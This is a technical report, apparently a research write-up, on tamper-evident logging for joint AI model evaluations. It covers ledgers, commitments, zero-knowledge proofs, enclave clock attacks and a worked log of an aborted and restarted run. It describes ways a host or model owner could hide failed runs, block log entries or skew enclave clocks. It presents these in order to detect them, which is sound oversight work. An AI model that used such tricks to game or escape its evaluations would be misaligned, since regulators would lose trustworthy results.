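CORDE therefore identifies a ledger by a key pair that the ledger generates inside its enclaves. Each copy of the model's enclave is tied to one ledger's public key and gives users that key, which they check before sending any data. They later use the same key to check the signatures on their records. The ledger holds the keys to saved conversations and releases them only to enclaves tied to itself, so the provider can't reopen a conversation in an enclave tied to a different ledger.

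A joint evaluation could copy both measures. The owners would write the ledger's public key into their contract and give that public key to the regulator. The key holders would refuse to release the model or the test items to any enclave tied to another ledger. Otherwise, a host could restart the evaluation with a fresh ledger and call it the first run.

#### What the tests found

Shiina and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-32B on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, with a ledger of three nodes. They used 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an AI agent works with simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Tasks took an average of 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 without it, a difference of 0.44%. The agent made about 18.5 outside calls per task, and recording each one took about 43 milliseconds. In a separate test, the ledger's throughput levelled off at about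 880 records a second.

The team compared the records with what the simulated services had received, and all 13,402 requests matched. When they made the ledger fail, the messages did not go out. They also confirmed that the software rejected altered, missing and outdated records, and records from the wrong ledger.

These figures suggest that an evaluation of an AI agent could log every outside call without much delay. Recording all 13,402 requests took less than 10 minutes out of about 31 hours of running time. If each record also had to wait half a second for witness cosignatures, the running time would rise by nearly two hours, or 6%. Logging the replies too would roughly double the added time, unless the evaluation grouped several records under one checkpoint.

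The comparison also showed that long agent tasks can be repeated exactly under controlled conditions, though it covered only one model on one type of machine. In all 723 pairs of runs, the model made the same requests and gave the same final answers. The team had switched off random token selection and used a setting that stops other requests in a batch from affecting the calculation.

#### Limits

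The agent solved only 13% of the tasks, with or without CORDE, so the test provides little evidence about more capable agents that make calls much faster. The tests are also not a formal proof, and users still have to trust several parts of the software, including the program that runs the model.

If most of the ledger's nodes fail, CORDE can't record anything, and all disclosures stop. If the nodes lose their memory, the ledger's key is lost. A replacement ledger has a new key, and users can no longer retrieve their old records in a form they can verify. In an evaluation, this would erase the history of failed runs unless the owners had kept copies.

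CORDE uses no outside witnesses, so a physical attack on the ledger's enclaves could defeat it, as with any CCF ledger. Shiina and colleagues assume that the hardware is secure, and that a provider will avoid any trick that causes an error users can see, because it wants to keep their trust. The second assumption is reasonable for a company with many customers, but much less so for a model owner facing one bad result, who might prefer an unexplained error.

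### Blocking the log

Both rules let anyone who can keep entries out of the log block the release of keys or results. The log's operator can refuse entries. Three of seven witnesses can block a checkpoint that needs five cosignatures. The host can drop the enclave's messages.

The main reply is that a blocker has to act without knowing the result. Suppose a model passes 20% of runs. If its owner blocks some runs at random, the model still passes 20% of the rest. Blocking helps only if the owner can tell how a run is going, perhaps because failing runs finish sooner. The owner could then stop the failing runs and have a 67% chance of a pass within five attempts, as with hidden reruns. But the log would contain a start with no end for each stopped run.

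Blocking can still deprive an honest owner of a result it has paid for. Using several logs, setting deadlines and agreeing in advance how to treat a blocked run all reduce the damage.

#### Several logs

With three independent logs, the owners can choose how many must contain an entry before the enclave or the key holders accept it.

| Logs that must contain the entry | Logs that must fail to block a run | Logs a reader must check to find every run |
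|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |

Requiring only one log makes the evaluation hardest to block, but a host could then put each run in a different log and hope that the regulator reads only one of them. Requiring two of three logs is a sensible compromise. One log can fail without stopping the evaluation, and any two runs share at least one log, which shows their order. The regulator should still try to read all three, because a dishonest log operator could supply a proof and then hide the entry.

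Both owners must be able to read every log. Gaddam and colleagues studied companies that belong to different private blockchains and found that proofs from several ledgers can't simply be added together. If the enclave accepted a proof from the model owner's private log, the model owner could post the token there and read the result while the test owner saw nothing. For larger groups, their solution requires each party with an enclave to share a ledger with every other party. Two owners therefore need at least one log that both can use.

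Extra logs don't stop the host from cutting the enclave off from all of them at once, but they make the host's excuses less believable. If all three logs kept accepting other entries and signing new checkpoints that afternoon, the host can't plausibly blame a log for the missing end entry.

#### Deadlines

The start entry can state when the run must end. If no end entry appears by then, every reader counts the run as aborted, and the key holders refuse to release its result. Without this rule, a party could hold back a finished run for months and log it when the timing suited them.

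Since the host may control the enclave's clock, the key holders can use the times in the witnesses' cosignatures instead. If they take the median of five witnesses' times, two dishonest witnesses can't move it outside the range that the three honest ones report.

Google's key service uses expiry dates for a similar purpose. If its keys last 30 days and collecting the data takes six, the program has 24 days to produce its results. The service takes the time from the operator's machines and never moves its recorded time backwards. Setting the clock far ahead makes the existing keys expire, which Cheu and colleagues regard as a reason for operators to keep it accurate. In a joint evaluation, a hostile host might set the clock ahead to end a run.

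Enclaves can measure elapsed time more safely than the time of day. In Ekiden, the enclave reads a trusted clock, creates a random number that the host must publish, and reads the clock again when proof of publication arrives. If the host delays the first reading, it only shortens its own time to respond.

A deadline also helps a blocker, which only has to hold out until the time runs out. The owners should therefore allow much more time than a normal run and a typical log outage would take.

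#### What a blocked run should count as

The owners also have to agree on what happens when a run is blocked. If a blocked run counted as a failure for the model, the test owner would have a reason to block runs, and if it counted as a pass, the model owner would. Recording it as an abort favours neither owner, but a party that wants no result could still keep blocking runs. The contract could set a maximum number of unexplained aborts, after which the evaluation moves to a different host and any log that was unavailable is replaced.

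## Keeping the contents of log entries secret

Hashing a value doesn't keep it secret if there are few possibilities to try. Suppose a log entry contains the hash of a model's score, a whole number from 0 to 100, instead of the score itself. Anyone who reads the entry can hash each possible score and compare the result with the hash in the log. Finding the match takes at most 101 guesses, which a computer can make in a fraction of a millisecond. A verdict of pass or fail takes at most two. Nobody could guess the weights of a secret model, but if the model is one that anyone can download, a reader can hash all the popular ones and see whether any of them matches.

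Readers can also test guesses about an entry against the hashes in Merkle tree proofs. In the seven-entry log described earlier, the inclusion proof for d3, the start of the second run, began with the leaf hash of d2, the record of the abort. A reader entitled to see only d3 could therefore guess the reason for the abort, hash the resulting record, and check whether it matched. Witnesses also receive leaf hashes in some consistency proofs, so even a private log needs protection against guessing.

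### Commitments

A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it, and whoever made the commitment can open it later. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, require two properties. A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about the data, and binding if its maker can't open it as anything else. Their version adds a random string r of 256 bits to the data D before hashing:

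```
c = H(D || r)
```

The maker of the commitment opens it by revealing D and r, so that anyone can recompute c. Before then, a reader testing a guess that the score is 73 would also have to guess r, which has 2^256 possible values. The maker would need to find a hash collision to open the commitment as a different score.

The length of r must be fixed in advance. Otherwise, someone who committed to the score 7 with a random string starting with 3 could later claim to have committed to 73 with a string one character shorter.

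The IETF's *RFC 9901*, a standard for digital credentials whose holders can reveal some fields and hide others, uses the same method. It recommends a random value of at least 128 bits and requires a new one for every field. If all the fields of a log entry shared one value, revealing the model's name would also disclose that value and let readers test guesses at the score.

The enclave should generate the random values, but others must also keep copies, because the enclave loses its memory when it stops. If only the model owner had the value for a failing score, that owner could claim to have lost it. Both owners should therefore receive the score and its random value under the release rules for results. The value for the model's hash can go to the model owner alone, and the value for the test items to the test owner alone. The contract can then treat refusal to open a commitment as a breach.

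Hash commitments are hiding only because nobody has enough computing power to try every r. Pedersen commitments, which Frankle and colleagues mention for the most sensitive uses, would remain hiding against unlimited computing power. They use two fixed elements, G and J, of a mathematical group:

```
c = G^m × J^r
```

For any c and any message m, some r makes the equation true, so c alone contains no information about m. The binding is weaker, because anyone who found the exponent that turns G into J could open a commitment as any message, and a large quantum computer could find that exponent. Hash commitments might therefore be better for logs needed to settle disputes many years later.

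### Four ways to keep entries secret

The owners can combine commitments, encryption and restricted access in several ways.

| Arrangement | What an outsider learns | Who can read the contents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments in a public log | Number, times and submitters of entries | Nobody, until someone opens an entry | The party with the data may lose it or refuse to open it |
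| Encrypted entries in a public log | The same, plus the approximate length of each entry | Anyone with the key | A leaked key exposes every old copy |
| A private log with witnesses | Nothing, unless someone shares a proof or a witness talks | Both owners | A regulator depends on the owners for access |
| Commitments opened to one adjudicator | The same as for a public log, plus the adjudicator's ruling | The adjudicator | The adjudicator may leak secrets or make mistakes |

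An advantage of encrypted entries, such as the private ones in CCF, is that the log itself stores the data. But some common encryption methods are not binding, which means that a sender can prepare an encrypted message that decrypts to different texts with different keys. An entry with an encrypted score should therefore also contain a commitment to the score. The software should also pad all entries to the same length, because otherwise a long error message would reveal that an entry records an abort rather than a result.

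Witnesses to a private log see its root, its size and some other hashes. Steele and colleagues warn that the size alone can be damaging. If a log contains only notices of security breaches, the receipt for a new notice shows how many breaches came before it. In a log dedicated to one evaluation, an outsider could estimate from a single receipt how many runs there had been. Sharing the log among many evaluations makes that estimate harder.

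The adjudicator in the fourth arrangement might be a court, a regulator or a program. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor inside an enclave reads the private material and answers a verifier's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The audited party keeps a private proof of what the auditor saw and how it reasoned, and could show this proof to a court. A quota limits the number of questions. Each answer has four possible values, so it reveals at most two bits, and 20 answers reveal at most 40 bits. That is far too little to leak a set of test items, but enough to reveal about six exact scores.

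### What an outsider can still see

Frankle and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information about a secret process: that something exists, how it relates to other things, what it contains and when it happened. A commitment hides only the contents, so an outsider reading a public evaluation log could still see how many runs there were, when they took place, who took part and how each one ended.

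The information in the endings has an upper limit. If each run can end in m visibly different ways, N runs can produce m^N different sequences, so the endings reveal at most

```
log2(m^N) = N log2 m bits
```

If the log shows only whether a run finished or aborted, m is 2, and five runs reveal at most 5 bits. If it also distinguishes between crashes, missed deadlines and stops by an owner, m is 4 and the limit is 10 bits. The average is lower when some endings are rare. For example, if 90% of runs finish and the log shows only finished or aborted, the average is about 0.47 bits per run.

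The upper limit still matters because a party might deliberately choose how runs end. For example, the model owner's code, which handles the secret test items inside the enclave, could crash whenever an item mentions a particular virus. The model owner would then learn from the abort that such an item exists. Limiting the number of runs limits how many facts the code could leak this way.

Finishing times can reveal much more. If a run may last up to an hour and the log gives its end to the second, there are 3,600 possible times. With two kinds of ending, m is 7,200, and five runs could reveal 64 bits. The enclave can bring this back to 5 bits by holding every result until a fixed time. If a run crashed, readers would learn of it at that same time, when no result appeared. The host could still observe the machine directly, so the delay hides the finishing time only from others.

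If each outside call an AI agent makes during an evaluation gets its own public entry, anyone reading the log can see the number and timing of the calls, which show how the agent works. A private ledger could instead record each call before it happens and publish only a single root hash after the run.

Names are also hard to hide. *RFC 9901* points out that a vaccine credential from a drug rehabilitation centre reveals something about its holder even if every field is hidden. A developer's appearance in a log used only for biological weapons tests would be similarly revealing, so the log should have a neutral name and cover many kinds of evaluation.

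The owners could go further and replace their names with commitments. *Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) does this for people who sign open-source software. The public can check that an authorised person signed a package without learning who it was. But the signers can no longer monitor the public record for misuse of their identities. Model owners would likewise be unable to spot an entry in an evaluation log that falsely listed them as participants.

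### Fixed schedules and dummy entries

*DP-Sync* (Wang, Bater and colleagues, 2021) shows how the timing of uploads can reveal information even when the records are encrypted. In its example, sensors in a building send an encrypted record to a database whenever they detect someone. One morning, when only one person has entered, the building's administrator sees three uploads, ten seconds apart. Only the third floor has three sensors spaced ten seconds' walk apart, so the administrator knows, without decrypting anything, that the person went there.

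A sensor can avoid this by uploading a record every minute, using a dummy when it has nothing to report. Once encrypted, a dummy looks the same as a real record. Wang and colleagues also designed a method that uses fewer resources and uploads a batch at regular intervals. The number of records in each batch is the true number plus a small random number, positive or negative. Dummies fill any extra places, and leftover records wait for a later batch. The method satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the uploads can reveal about any one record.

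They tested the methods on a month of New York taxi data, with 18,429 trips over 43,200 minutes. They compared the methods on a query that counts trips by pickup location.

| Upload rule | Data stored | Query time, relative to immediate upload | Average number of records waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 943.5 MB | 1 | 0 |
| Every minute, with dummies | 2,211.8 MB | 2.7 | 0 |
| Every 30 minutes, in batches of random size | 979.1 MB | 1.2 | 10.9 |

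The random batches saved a lot of space, but they work poorly for an evaluation. The enclave can't load the model until the log contains the start entry, and that entry might miss one batch and have to wait for the next.

A fixed schedule is practical because an evaluation log is small. With one entry an hour, the log would gain 8,760 entries a year. If each checkpoint had five cosignatures in the newer, quantum-resistant format, a year of cosignatures would take up about 106 MB. Start and end entries would each wait half an hour on average. With one entry a minute, the average wait would fall to 30 seconds, and a year of cosignatures would take up 6.4 GB. The schedule would also solve the idle-log problem, since readers would notice a missing entry even when no run was taking place.

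A dishonest party could also hide a failed run by passing it off as a dummy. To prevent this, each dummy should be a commitment to the word "dummy", padded to the length of a real entry. The owners would open every entry to the regulator, including the dummies, and any entry that nobody could open would count as a run. A program could check a year of hourly entries almost instantly.

Dummies can also be useful within an entry. If only aborted runs have a field for the reason, the extra hash reveals that a run was aborted. *RFC 9901* recommends adding decoy hashes when the number of fields would reveal something, and notes that they make the credential larger.

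### AUDIT: public records of secret surveillance orders

The most detailed test of these methods comes from outside AI. US judges can order technology companies to hand over users' data, and they often keep the orders secret and forbid the companies from telling the users. Judge Stephen Smith, a critic of the practice, has observed that courts forget many of these orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed publishing a cover sheet with basic facts about each order. Frankle and colleagues designed a cryptographic alternative, which MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* calls AUDIT.

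AUDIT uses an append-only public ledger and works as follows:

  1. A judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it, together with the date when its secrecy expires.
  2. A law enforcement agency sends the company a request for data. It posts a commitment to the request and a proof that the request complies with the order.
  3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment. It posts a commitment to its response and a proof that the response complies with the order, then sends the agency the data.
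  4. When the secrecy expires, anyone can ask the court to open its commitment.

The proofs in steps 2 and 3 are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover can always produce a valid proof of a true statement, but nobody can feasibly produce one for a false statement. Frankle and colleagues implemented three kinds of statement and tested them on messages of up to 1,232 bytes.

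| Statement | Size of the key for checking proofs | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|
| I can open this commitment | 10.6 KB | A few milliseconds |
| These two commitments contain the same data | 20.8 KB | A few milliseconds |
| This commitment contains the same data as one of 100 others | 1.0 MB | 40 milliseconds |
| This commitment contains the same data as one of 1,000 others | 10.2 MB | 338 milliseconds |

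An agency could use the second statement to prove that the email address in its request is the one the judge approved. The proof reveals which order the request relied on, and so perhaps which judge approved it and when. The "one of many" statement hides the order among a hundred or a thousand others, but proving it takes more computation.

Each proof was 287 bytes long. Creating one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and required a separate key of up to hundreds of megabytes. That time and key size would be acceptable for an evaluation log with a few dozen entries.

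The set-up is a bigger risk. Generating the keys requires random numbers, and anyone who learned those numbers could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues therefore suggest that several institutions generate the keys jointly. This method is safe if at least one institution is honest and destroys its share of the random numbers. In a joint evaluation, both owners could take part, so neither would have to trust the other.

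#### Adding up secret numbers

AUDIT also lets the courts publish totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google, without any court revealing its own figure. It uses secure multiparty computation, so the courts exchange only scrambled data. When every judge took part equally, the computing time grew with the square of the number of judges, and computing a total for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes.

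Frankle and colleagues then arranged the calculation to match the hierarchy of the courts. Each judge splits a number into 12 shares and sends one to each of the 12 federal appeals courts. All 12 shares together determine the number, but any 11 reveal nothing about it. The appeals courts do the rest of the calculation, so the judges' computers can go offline. Once the shares had arrived, adding up the figures of 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had issued more than a given number of orders was much slower, taking tens of minutes for about 250 judges.

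A group of AI developers could use this method to publish the total number of aborted runs in a year. If the group had only two developers, each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's. Frankle and colleagues also warn that publishing totals frequently can reveal too much about individual cases.

#### Faster proofs

AUDIT's proofs are slow to create because they have to describe every step of the SHA-256 hash function. Pedersen commitments have a simpler structure, and Merrill and colleagues took only 188 microseconds to prove that two commitments contained the same data and 272 microseconds to check the proof. A model owner could use such a proof to show that a restarted run used the same model as the aborted one, without revealing the model's hash.

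The proof works because dividing two commitments to the same message m removes the message:

```
c1      = G^m × J^r1
c2      = G^m × J^r2
c1 / c2 = J^(r1 - r2)
```

The prover then only has to show that it knows the exponent d = r1 − r2. One standard way to do this has three steps:

  1. The prover picks a random number k and sends K = J^k.
  2. The verifier replies with a random number e.
  3. The prover sends s = k + e × d, and the verifier checks that J^s = K × (c1 / c2)^e.

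The number k hides d from the verifier. If the two messages differed, the quotient would also contain a power of G, and the prover couldn't answer without knowing how G and J are related. To post the proof in a log, the prover computes e by hashing K and the two commitments, so the verifier doesn't have to send it.

If the model owner had changed a single weight, it couldn't produce the proof. The log would then show that the model had changed, but not how.

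Multiplying Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the values they hide. *Private, Auditable, and Distributed Ledger for Financial Institutes* (2025) uses this property to prove an account's balance without revealing the transactions behind it. In an evaluation log, the same method could be used, for example, to prove the total cost of all the runs while keeping each run's cost secret.

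Proofs about longer chains of events are less developed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers proving that a chain of permissions passed between AI agents followed a policy, without revealing the chain. It says research is still needed on which parts of the chain anyone can prove, and with how much overhead.

#### When the log doesn't match events

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that secret entries are consistent with each other, but not that they are true. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot guarantee that logged events match real ones. For example, an agency might commit to one request and send the company another. The company would see the difference and could tell the judge, so each party has some reason to record its own actions honestly. But if the agency and the company cooperate, they can post nothing, or post false entries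 that are consistent with each other.

For that case, AUDIT relies on the legal system. When the agency presents the data as evidence in a trial, the judge should check that the matching entries are in the ledger. A regulator could apply the same rule to evaluations and reject any result without a complete record. The rule would not expose a failed evaluation that both owners ran outside the system and never mentioned.

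AUDIT also assumes that judges follow the rules, even if they are curious about one another's cases. In an evaluation between rivals, no party can be assumed to do so. The enclave can partly make up for this by loading the model only after the log contains the start entry.

Reports of misconduct also need checking. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) describes an earlier protocol that was meant to hold an authority to account using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs in a public log. Researchers later discovered that anyone subject to the authority's decisions could falsely accuse it of misbehaving.

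### A record of AI grant evaluations

A more recent design is closer to AI testing. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes that public agencies run a language model in an enclave to help assess applications for research funding. Applicants should not see the scoring rubric, because they would write their proposals to suit it. But an auditor should be able to confirm that the agency used the approved model and rubric and did not alter the application.

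Bicakci considers zero-knowledge proofs of a model's whole calculation too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters, so the design relies on attestation instead. For each application, the enclave signs a record with eight fields and sends it to a log with a Merkle tree. The hashes use SHA-3, with no random values mixed in.

| Field | What it covers | Who could guess the contents |
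|---|---|---|
| Original file hash | The application exactly as submitted | Anyone with a copy of the file |
| Cleaned text hash | The visible text, without hidden instructions or metadata | Anyone with the text, in any format |
| Model input hash | The instructions, the rubric and the cleaned text | An applicant who can narrow down the instructions and rubric |
| Output hash | The scores and written comments | Nobody needs to, because the output is in the same record |
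| Measurement | The software, weights, rubric and instructions | Someone with copies of all of them |
| Attestation | The chip's signature on the measurement | Nothing to guess |
| Timestamp | The time of the evaluation | Nothing to guess |
| Output | The scores and comments themselves | Already readable |

The log must therefore be private, or the scores must be encrypted. Even then, an applicant might be able to work out the secret rubric, because the agency also publishes a manifest with separate hashes of the approved model, rubric, instructions and software. Suppose an applicant has seen an old rubric and knows that only the weights of its five criteria have changed, each to a whole number from 0 to 10. There are 11^5 = 161,051 possible combinations, and a laptop could hash all the resulting rubrics in about a second. The applicant could then find the new weights by checking which hash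 matches the one in the manifest.

The agency could fix this by adding a 256-bit random value to the rubric file before hashing it. That would protect both the manifest and the measurement, since both depend on the file. The hashes of the application and the model input need their own random values, which the enclave could generate and the agency would give to the auditor. The record should contain the encrypted output, with a commitment to the output in place of its plain hash.

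In a joint evaluation, the test items would replace the application, and the scoring code would replace the rubric. The output might be a single score with no written comments, so removing it and leaving its plain hash would again let someone recover the score by hashing at most 101 guesses.

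## A worked log of a joint evaluation with an abort and a restart

As far as public documents show, nobody has built a log that records the runs, aborts and restarts of a joint AI evaluation. The design below combines published parts, but nobody has tested the combination. Its enclave works much like the one Schnabl and colleagues built, except that it also records the start and end of every run. Seven witnesses follow the log, and five must cosign each checkpoint. A group of key holders releases the keys to the model, the test items and the result only after receiving proof that the matching entry is in the log.

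In the example, the test has 500 items and the pass mark is 400. The host is a cloud company that neither owner fully trusts, and a regulator will read the log later.

### The events and their fields

The closest published format, drafted in Kamimura's *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (2026), records requests that AI services refuse rather than joint evaluations. The service logs each request as an "attempt" before judging whether the request is safe. Every attempt must then have exactly one outcome: a refusal, a generated answer or an error. If the service could log attempts afterwards, it could leave out the requests it had handled badly.

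An evaluation needs more kinds of entry, because a run takes hours, depends on several parties and may have to start again. Every entry in the example has the same basic fields:

```
evaluation   an identifier that the owners fixed in their contract
number       0, 1, 2 ... with no gaps
event        one of eight names
run          1 for the first run, 2 for the second
previous     hash of the entry before it in this evaluation
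checkpoint   hash of the newest cosigned checkpoint the writer has seen
details      the fields for this event
signatures
```

The details and signatures depend on the event.

| Event | Details | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement registered | Measurement of the approved software; commitments to the model and the test items; lists of witnesses and key holders; time limits; maximum number of runs | Both owners |
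| Enclave attested | Attestation with the measurement and the enclave's new public key | The hardware and the enclave |
| Run opened | Commitments to the model and test items in use | The enclave and both owners |
| Progress signal | Signal number; answers and correct answers so far, encrypted for the regulator | The enclave |
| Run aborted | Number of the last signal; stated cause, encrypted, with a commitment | The enclave, or the party that reports the abort |
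| Restart authorised | Starting point of the new run; new commitments if the model or the items have changed | Both owners |
| Run closed | Encrypted result, with a commitment | The enclave |
| Result released | The key to the result, encrypted separately for each owner | The key holders |

The hardware can also attest to the enclave's later entries. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, software can request a new attestation at any time and include up to 1,024 bytes of its own data in the signed document, according to Amazon Web Services' *Verifying the root of trust*. A log entry's hash takes up only 32 of those bytes.

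The entries have no time field because the writer's clock may be wrong. Readers instead use the witness time, the median of the timestamps in the witnesses' cosignatures on the first checkpoint that covers the entry.

Events may follow one another only in this order:

```
agreement registered -> enclave attested
enclave attested     -> run opened, or another enclave attested
run opened           -> progress signal, run aborted or run closed
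progress signal      -> progress signal, run aborted or run closed
run aborted          -> restart authorised, or nothing
restart authorised   -> enclave attested
run closed           -> result released
```

The host may replace an attested enclave that fails before its run opens, because that enclave has not yet received any secrets.

An ordinary log accepts entries in any order, so the key holders check the order before they release anything, and each enclave checks it before it opens a run. They also restrict who may report an abort, because otherwise a party could end a healthy run by posting a notice that it had failed. In the example, a party other than the enclave may report an abort only after two progress signals in a row are missing.

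### One evaluation from start to finish

In this evaluation, the machine loses power during the first run, and the second run finishes. M and T are the commitments to the model and the test items, and E1 and E2 are the public keys of the two enclaves.

| No. | Witness time | Run | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 08:10 | – | Agreement registered | M and T; a signal every 15 minutes; result two hours after opening; six-hour limit; at most three runs |
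| 1 | 08:55 | 1 | Enclave attested | E1 |
| 2 | 09:00 | 1 | Run opened | M and T |
| 3–5 | 09:15, 09:30, 09:45 | 1 | Progress signals 1–3 | Encrypted scores |
| 6 | 10:25 | 1 | Run aborted | Reported by the host; last signal 3; power failure |
| 7 | 13:00 | 2 | Restart authorised | Same M and T; start from the first item |
| 8 | 13:25 | 2 | Enclave attested | E2 |
| 9 | 13:30 | 2 | Run opened | M and T |
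| 10–16 | 13:45 to 15:15 | 2 | Progress signals 1–7 | Encrypted scores |
| 17 | 15:30 | 2 | Run closed | Encrypted result |
| 18 | 15:32 | 2 | Result released | A copy of the key for each owner |

Once entry 2 is in the log, the key holders encrypt the keys with E1 and send them to the enclave. The enclave decrypts the model and the test items and checks them against M and T. If the model owner had supplied a different model, the check would fail and the enclave would sign an abort entry giving that reason.

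The power fails at 09:52. The signals due at 10:00 and 10:15 don't appear, so the host may now report an abort. Entry 6 in full looks like this:

```
evaluation   7f3a...
number       6
event        run aborted
run          1
previous     hash of entry 5
checkpoint   hash of the checkpoint cosigned at 10:20
details      last signal: 3
             cause: encrypted text, with a commitment
signatures   host
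```

Both owners then sign entry 7 to authorise a restart. The entries form a hash chain, so nobody can leave out the abort and present the second run's records as the complete history. The enclave also includes the run number in the signed result, so a customer who sees only the result can tell there was an earlier run and ask what happened to it.

The second enclave may finish before 15:30, but it holds the result until then so that the finishing time reveals nothing. The key holders post the result's decryption key in the log, where both owners can read it at the same time.

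### A run with no closing entry

If the host had reported nothing after the power failure, the log would stop at entry 5. The agreement allows six hours for a run, so after 15:00 anyone who read the entries could see that run 1 had opened but not ended. The reader would not need the host's help, because the key holders would not release the keys until entry 2 was in the log.

Kamimura expresses the rule for refusals as an equation, which for an evaluation becomes:

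```
runs opened = runs closed + runs aborted
```

The totals can balance by accident, since a run with two endings would cancel out a run with none. A reader must therefore match each ending to its opening. An ending without an opening suggests a forged entry or a fault in the logging, and two endings for one run suggest corrupted data. In Kamimura's draft, an attempt without an outcome may still be in progress, but the six-hour limit rules that out here.

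Schneier and Kelsey used a committed start for the same purpose in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Their logging machine begins by sending a secret starting value to a trusted computer, so an attacker who later deletes the whole log can't pretend that it never existed. If the trusted computer doesn't reply in time, the machine writes an "abnormal close" entry with the reason. Without that entry, an attacker could delete the log and blame the gap on a lost reply. In an evaluation, a dishonest host could similarly claim that the keys never arrived and so run 1 never began. The owners should therefore count every opened run, whether or not the enclave received the keys.

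An unclosed run doesn't reveal its cause. Entries 0 to 5 would be exactly the same if:

  - the power failed;
  - the host switched off the machine;
  - someone unplugged the network cable;
  - the log refused the next signal;
  - the model's code crashed the enclave before it could report anything.

All of these leave the same gap because each works by preventing an entry.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), a system for finding faulty computers in a network, handles this problem with two verdicts. It "exposes" a computer only when there is proof of misbehaviour, such as signed messages that a correct computer could never have sent. It only "suspects" a computer that fails to acknowledge a message, because the message may just be slow or lost. The other computers stop dealing with the suspect until the acknowledgement arrives and the suspicion is withdrawn.

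An unclosed run likewise gives the owners grounds to suspect the host but doesn't prove that it misbehaved. They could refuse to authorise a restart until the host has reported the abort and let an inspector examine the machine. But a late explanation should not clear the host completely, because a host that stopped the run on purpose could also send one.

### When the abort happened

A host that explains an abort will usually say when it happened, and others can check that time against outside records. The enclave's own clock is poor evidence of the time, since Intel states that SGX enclaves on Linux servers can't get trusted time through SGX's own functions.

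Enclave clocks can be wrong even without an attack. Evervault's *How we built enclaves resolving clock drift in nitro enclaves* describes a clock that drifted by about a second a day. Evervault's temporary fix was to restart the enclaves periodically, which would be awkward in an evaluation that has to account for every restart.

#### Attacks on enclave clocks

A host can introduce much larger errors. Triad is a clock service in which several enclaves compare their times and occasionally consult an outside time server. Its code is not public, so Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne wrote their own version and attacked it in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025).

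Each enclave in this version counts the ticks of a counter on the processor. To learn how many ticks make a second, it asks the time server to answer some messages at once and others after one second, then compares the counts. The host can't read the messages, but it can guess which are which from how long the answers take. The attackers held back the one-second answers by another tenth of a second:

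```
honest:    2,900 million ticks in 1.0 s
attacked:  3,190 million ticks in 1.1 s, which the enclave takes for 1.0 s
```

The enclave then waited for 3,190 million ticks before counting a second, so its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second, or more than two hours a day. Delaying the immediate answers instead made the clock gain 113 milliseconds a second. Honest enclaves copied the fast clock, because an enclave in Triad always moves its clock forward to the latest time it receives from the others. A single dishonest host could therefore push their clocks arbitrarily far ahead.

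A fast clock could make the enclave sign an abort entry that gives the six-hour limit as the cause, and the host would appear to have done nothing. The enclave should therefore check deadlines against witness times, as the key holders do. The host can delay a new checkpoint but can't produce one with a future witness time.

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that resists these attacks much better. Its enclaves never adopt each other's times. Each enclave reports the time only while its clock agrees with the time server and with enough of the other enclaves, which it rechecks every second or two. In a test with one dishonest host out of three, that host's enclave stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time but could report the time during only 60% of the test.

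TriHaRd assumes that an attacker wants the clock to keep working so that users don't become suspicious. But the host of an evaluation might be happy for it to stop, since a broken clock is a good excuse for an abort.

Newer enclaves that hold a whole virtual machine have better clocks. Bettinger and colleagues explain that Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect the tick counter even from a host that controls the underlying software. But a counter measures only elapsed time, so the enclave still has to get the date and time from outside. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, points out that protecting the contents of network messages doesn't stop the host from delaying them.

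The usual method for setting a clock over a network shows why delays matter. The enclave sends a request at T1 and receives the answer at T4, both by its own clock. The server receives the request at T2 and answers at T3, by the server's clock. The enclave estimates its error as:

```
offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2
```

The formula assumes that messages take the same time in each direction. If the host holds back the answer for ten seconds, T4 is ten seconds later and the offset falls by five seconds. The enclave then sets its clock five seconds slow, unless it rejects answers that take too long.

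#### Bounds from witness times

Witnesses have their own clocks, which the host doesn't control. Their cosignatures can limit the period in which the abort happened, as the example shows:

  1. Signal 3 contains the hash of a checkpoint that the witnesses cosigned at 09:30. The hash covers the cosignatures, which nobody could have predicted, so the enclave was still running at some point after 09:30.
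  2. Signal 4 was due at 10:00. The log serves other evaluations too, and the witnesses cosigned a new checkpoint at 10:05. A reader who downloads the entries under that checkpoint finds that signal 4 is missing.
  3. The enclave therefore lost contact with the log between 09:30 and 10:05.

The five minutes after 10:00 allow for a slow clock. If the host had slowed the clock by 91 milliseconds per second, a 15-minute interval would have lasted 16.5 minutes, but signal 4 would still have arrived before 10:05.

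The owners could narrow this period by having the enclave ask the witnesses to re-sign the latest checkpoint just before each signal. Signal 3 would then show that the enclave was running after about 09:44. Sending a signal every minute as well would narrow the period to a few minutes. A two-hour run would produce about 120 signals, and five cosignatures for each would take up about 1.4 MB, even in the larger, quantum-resistant format.

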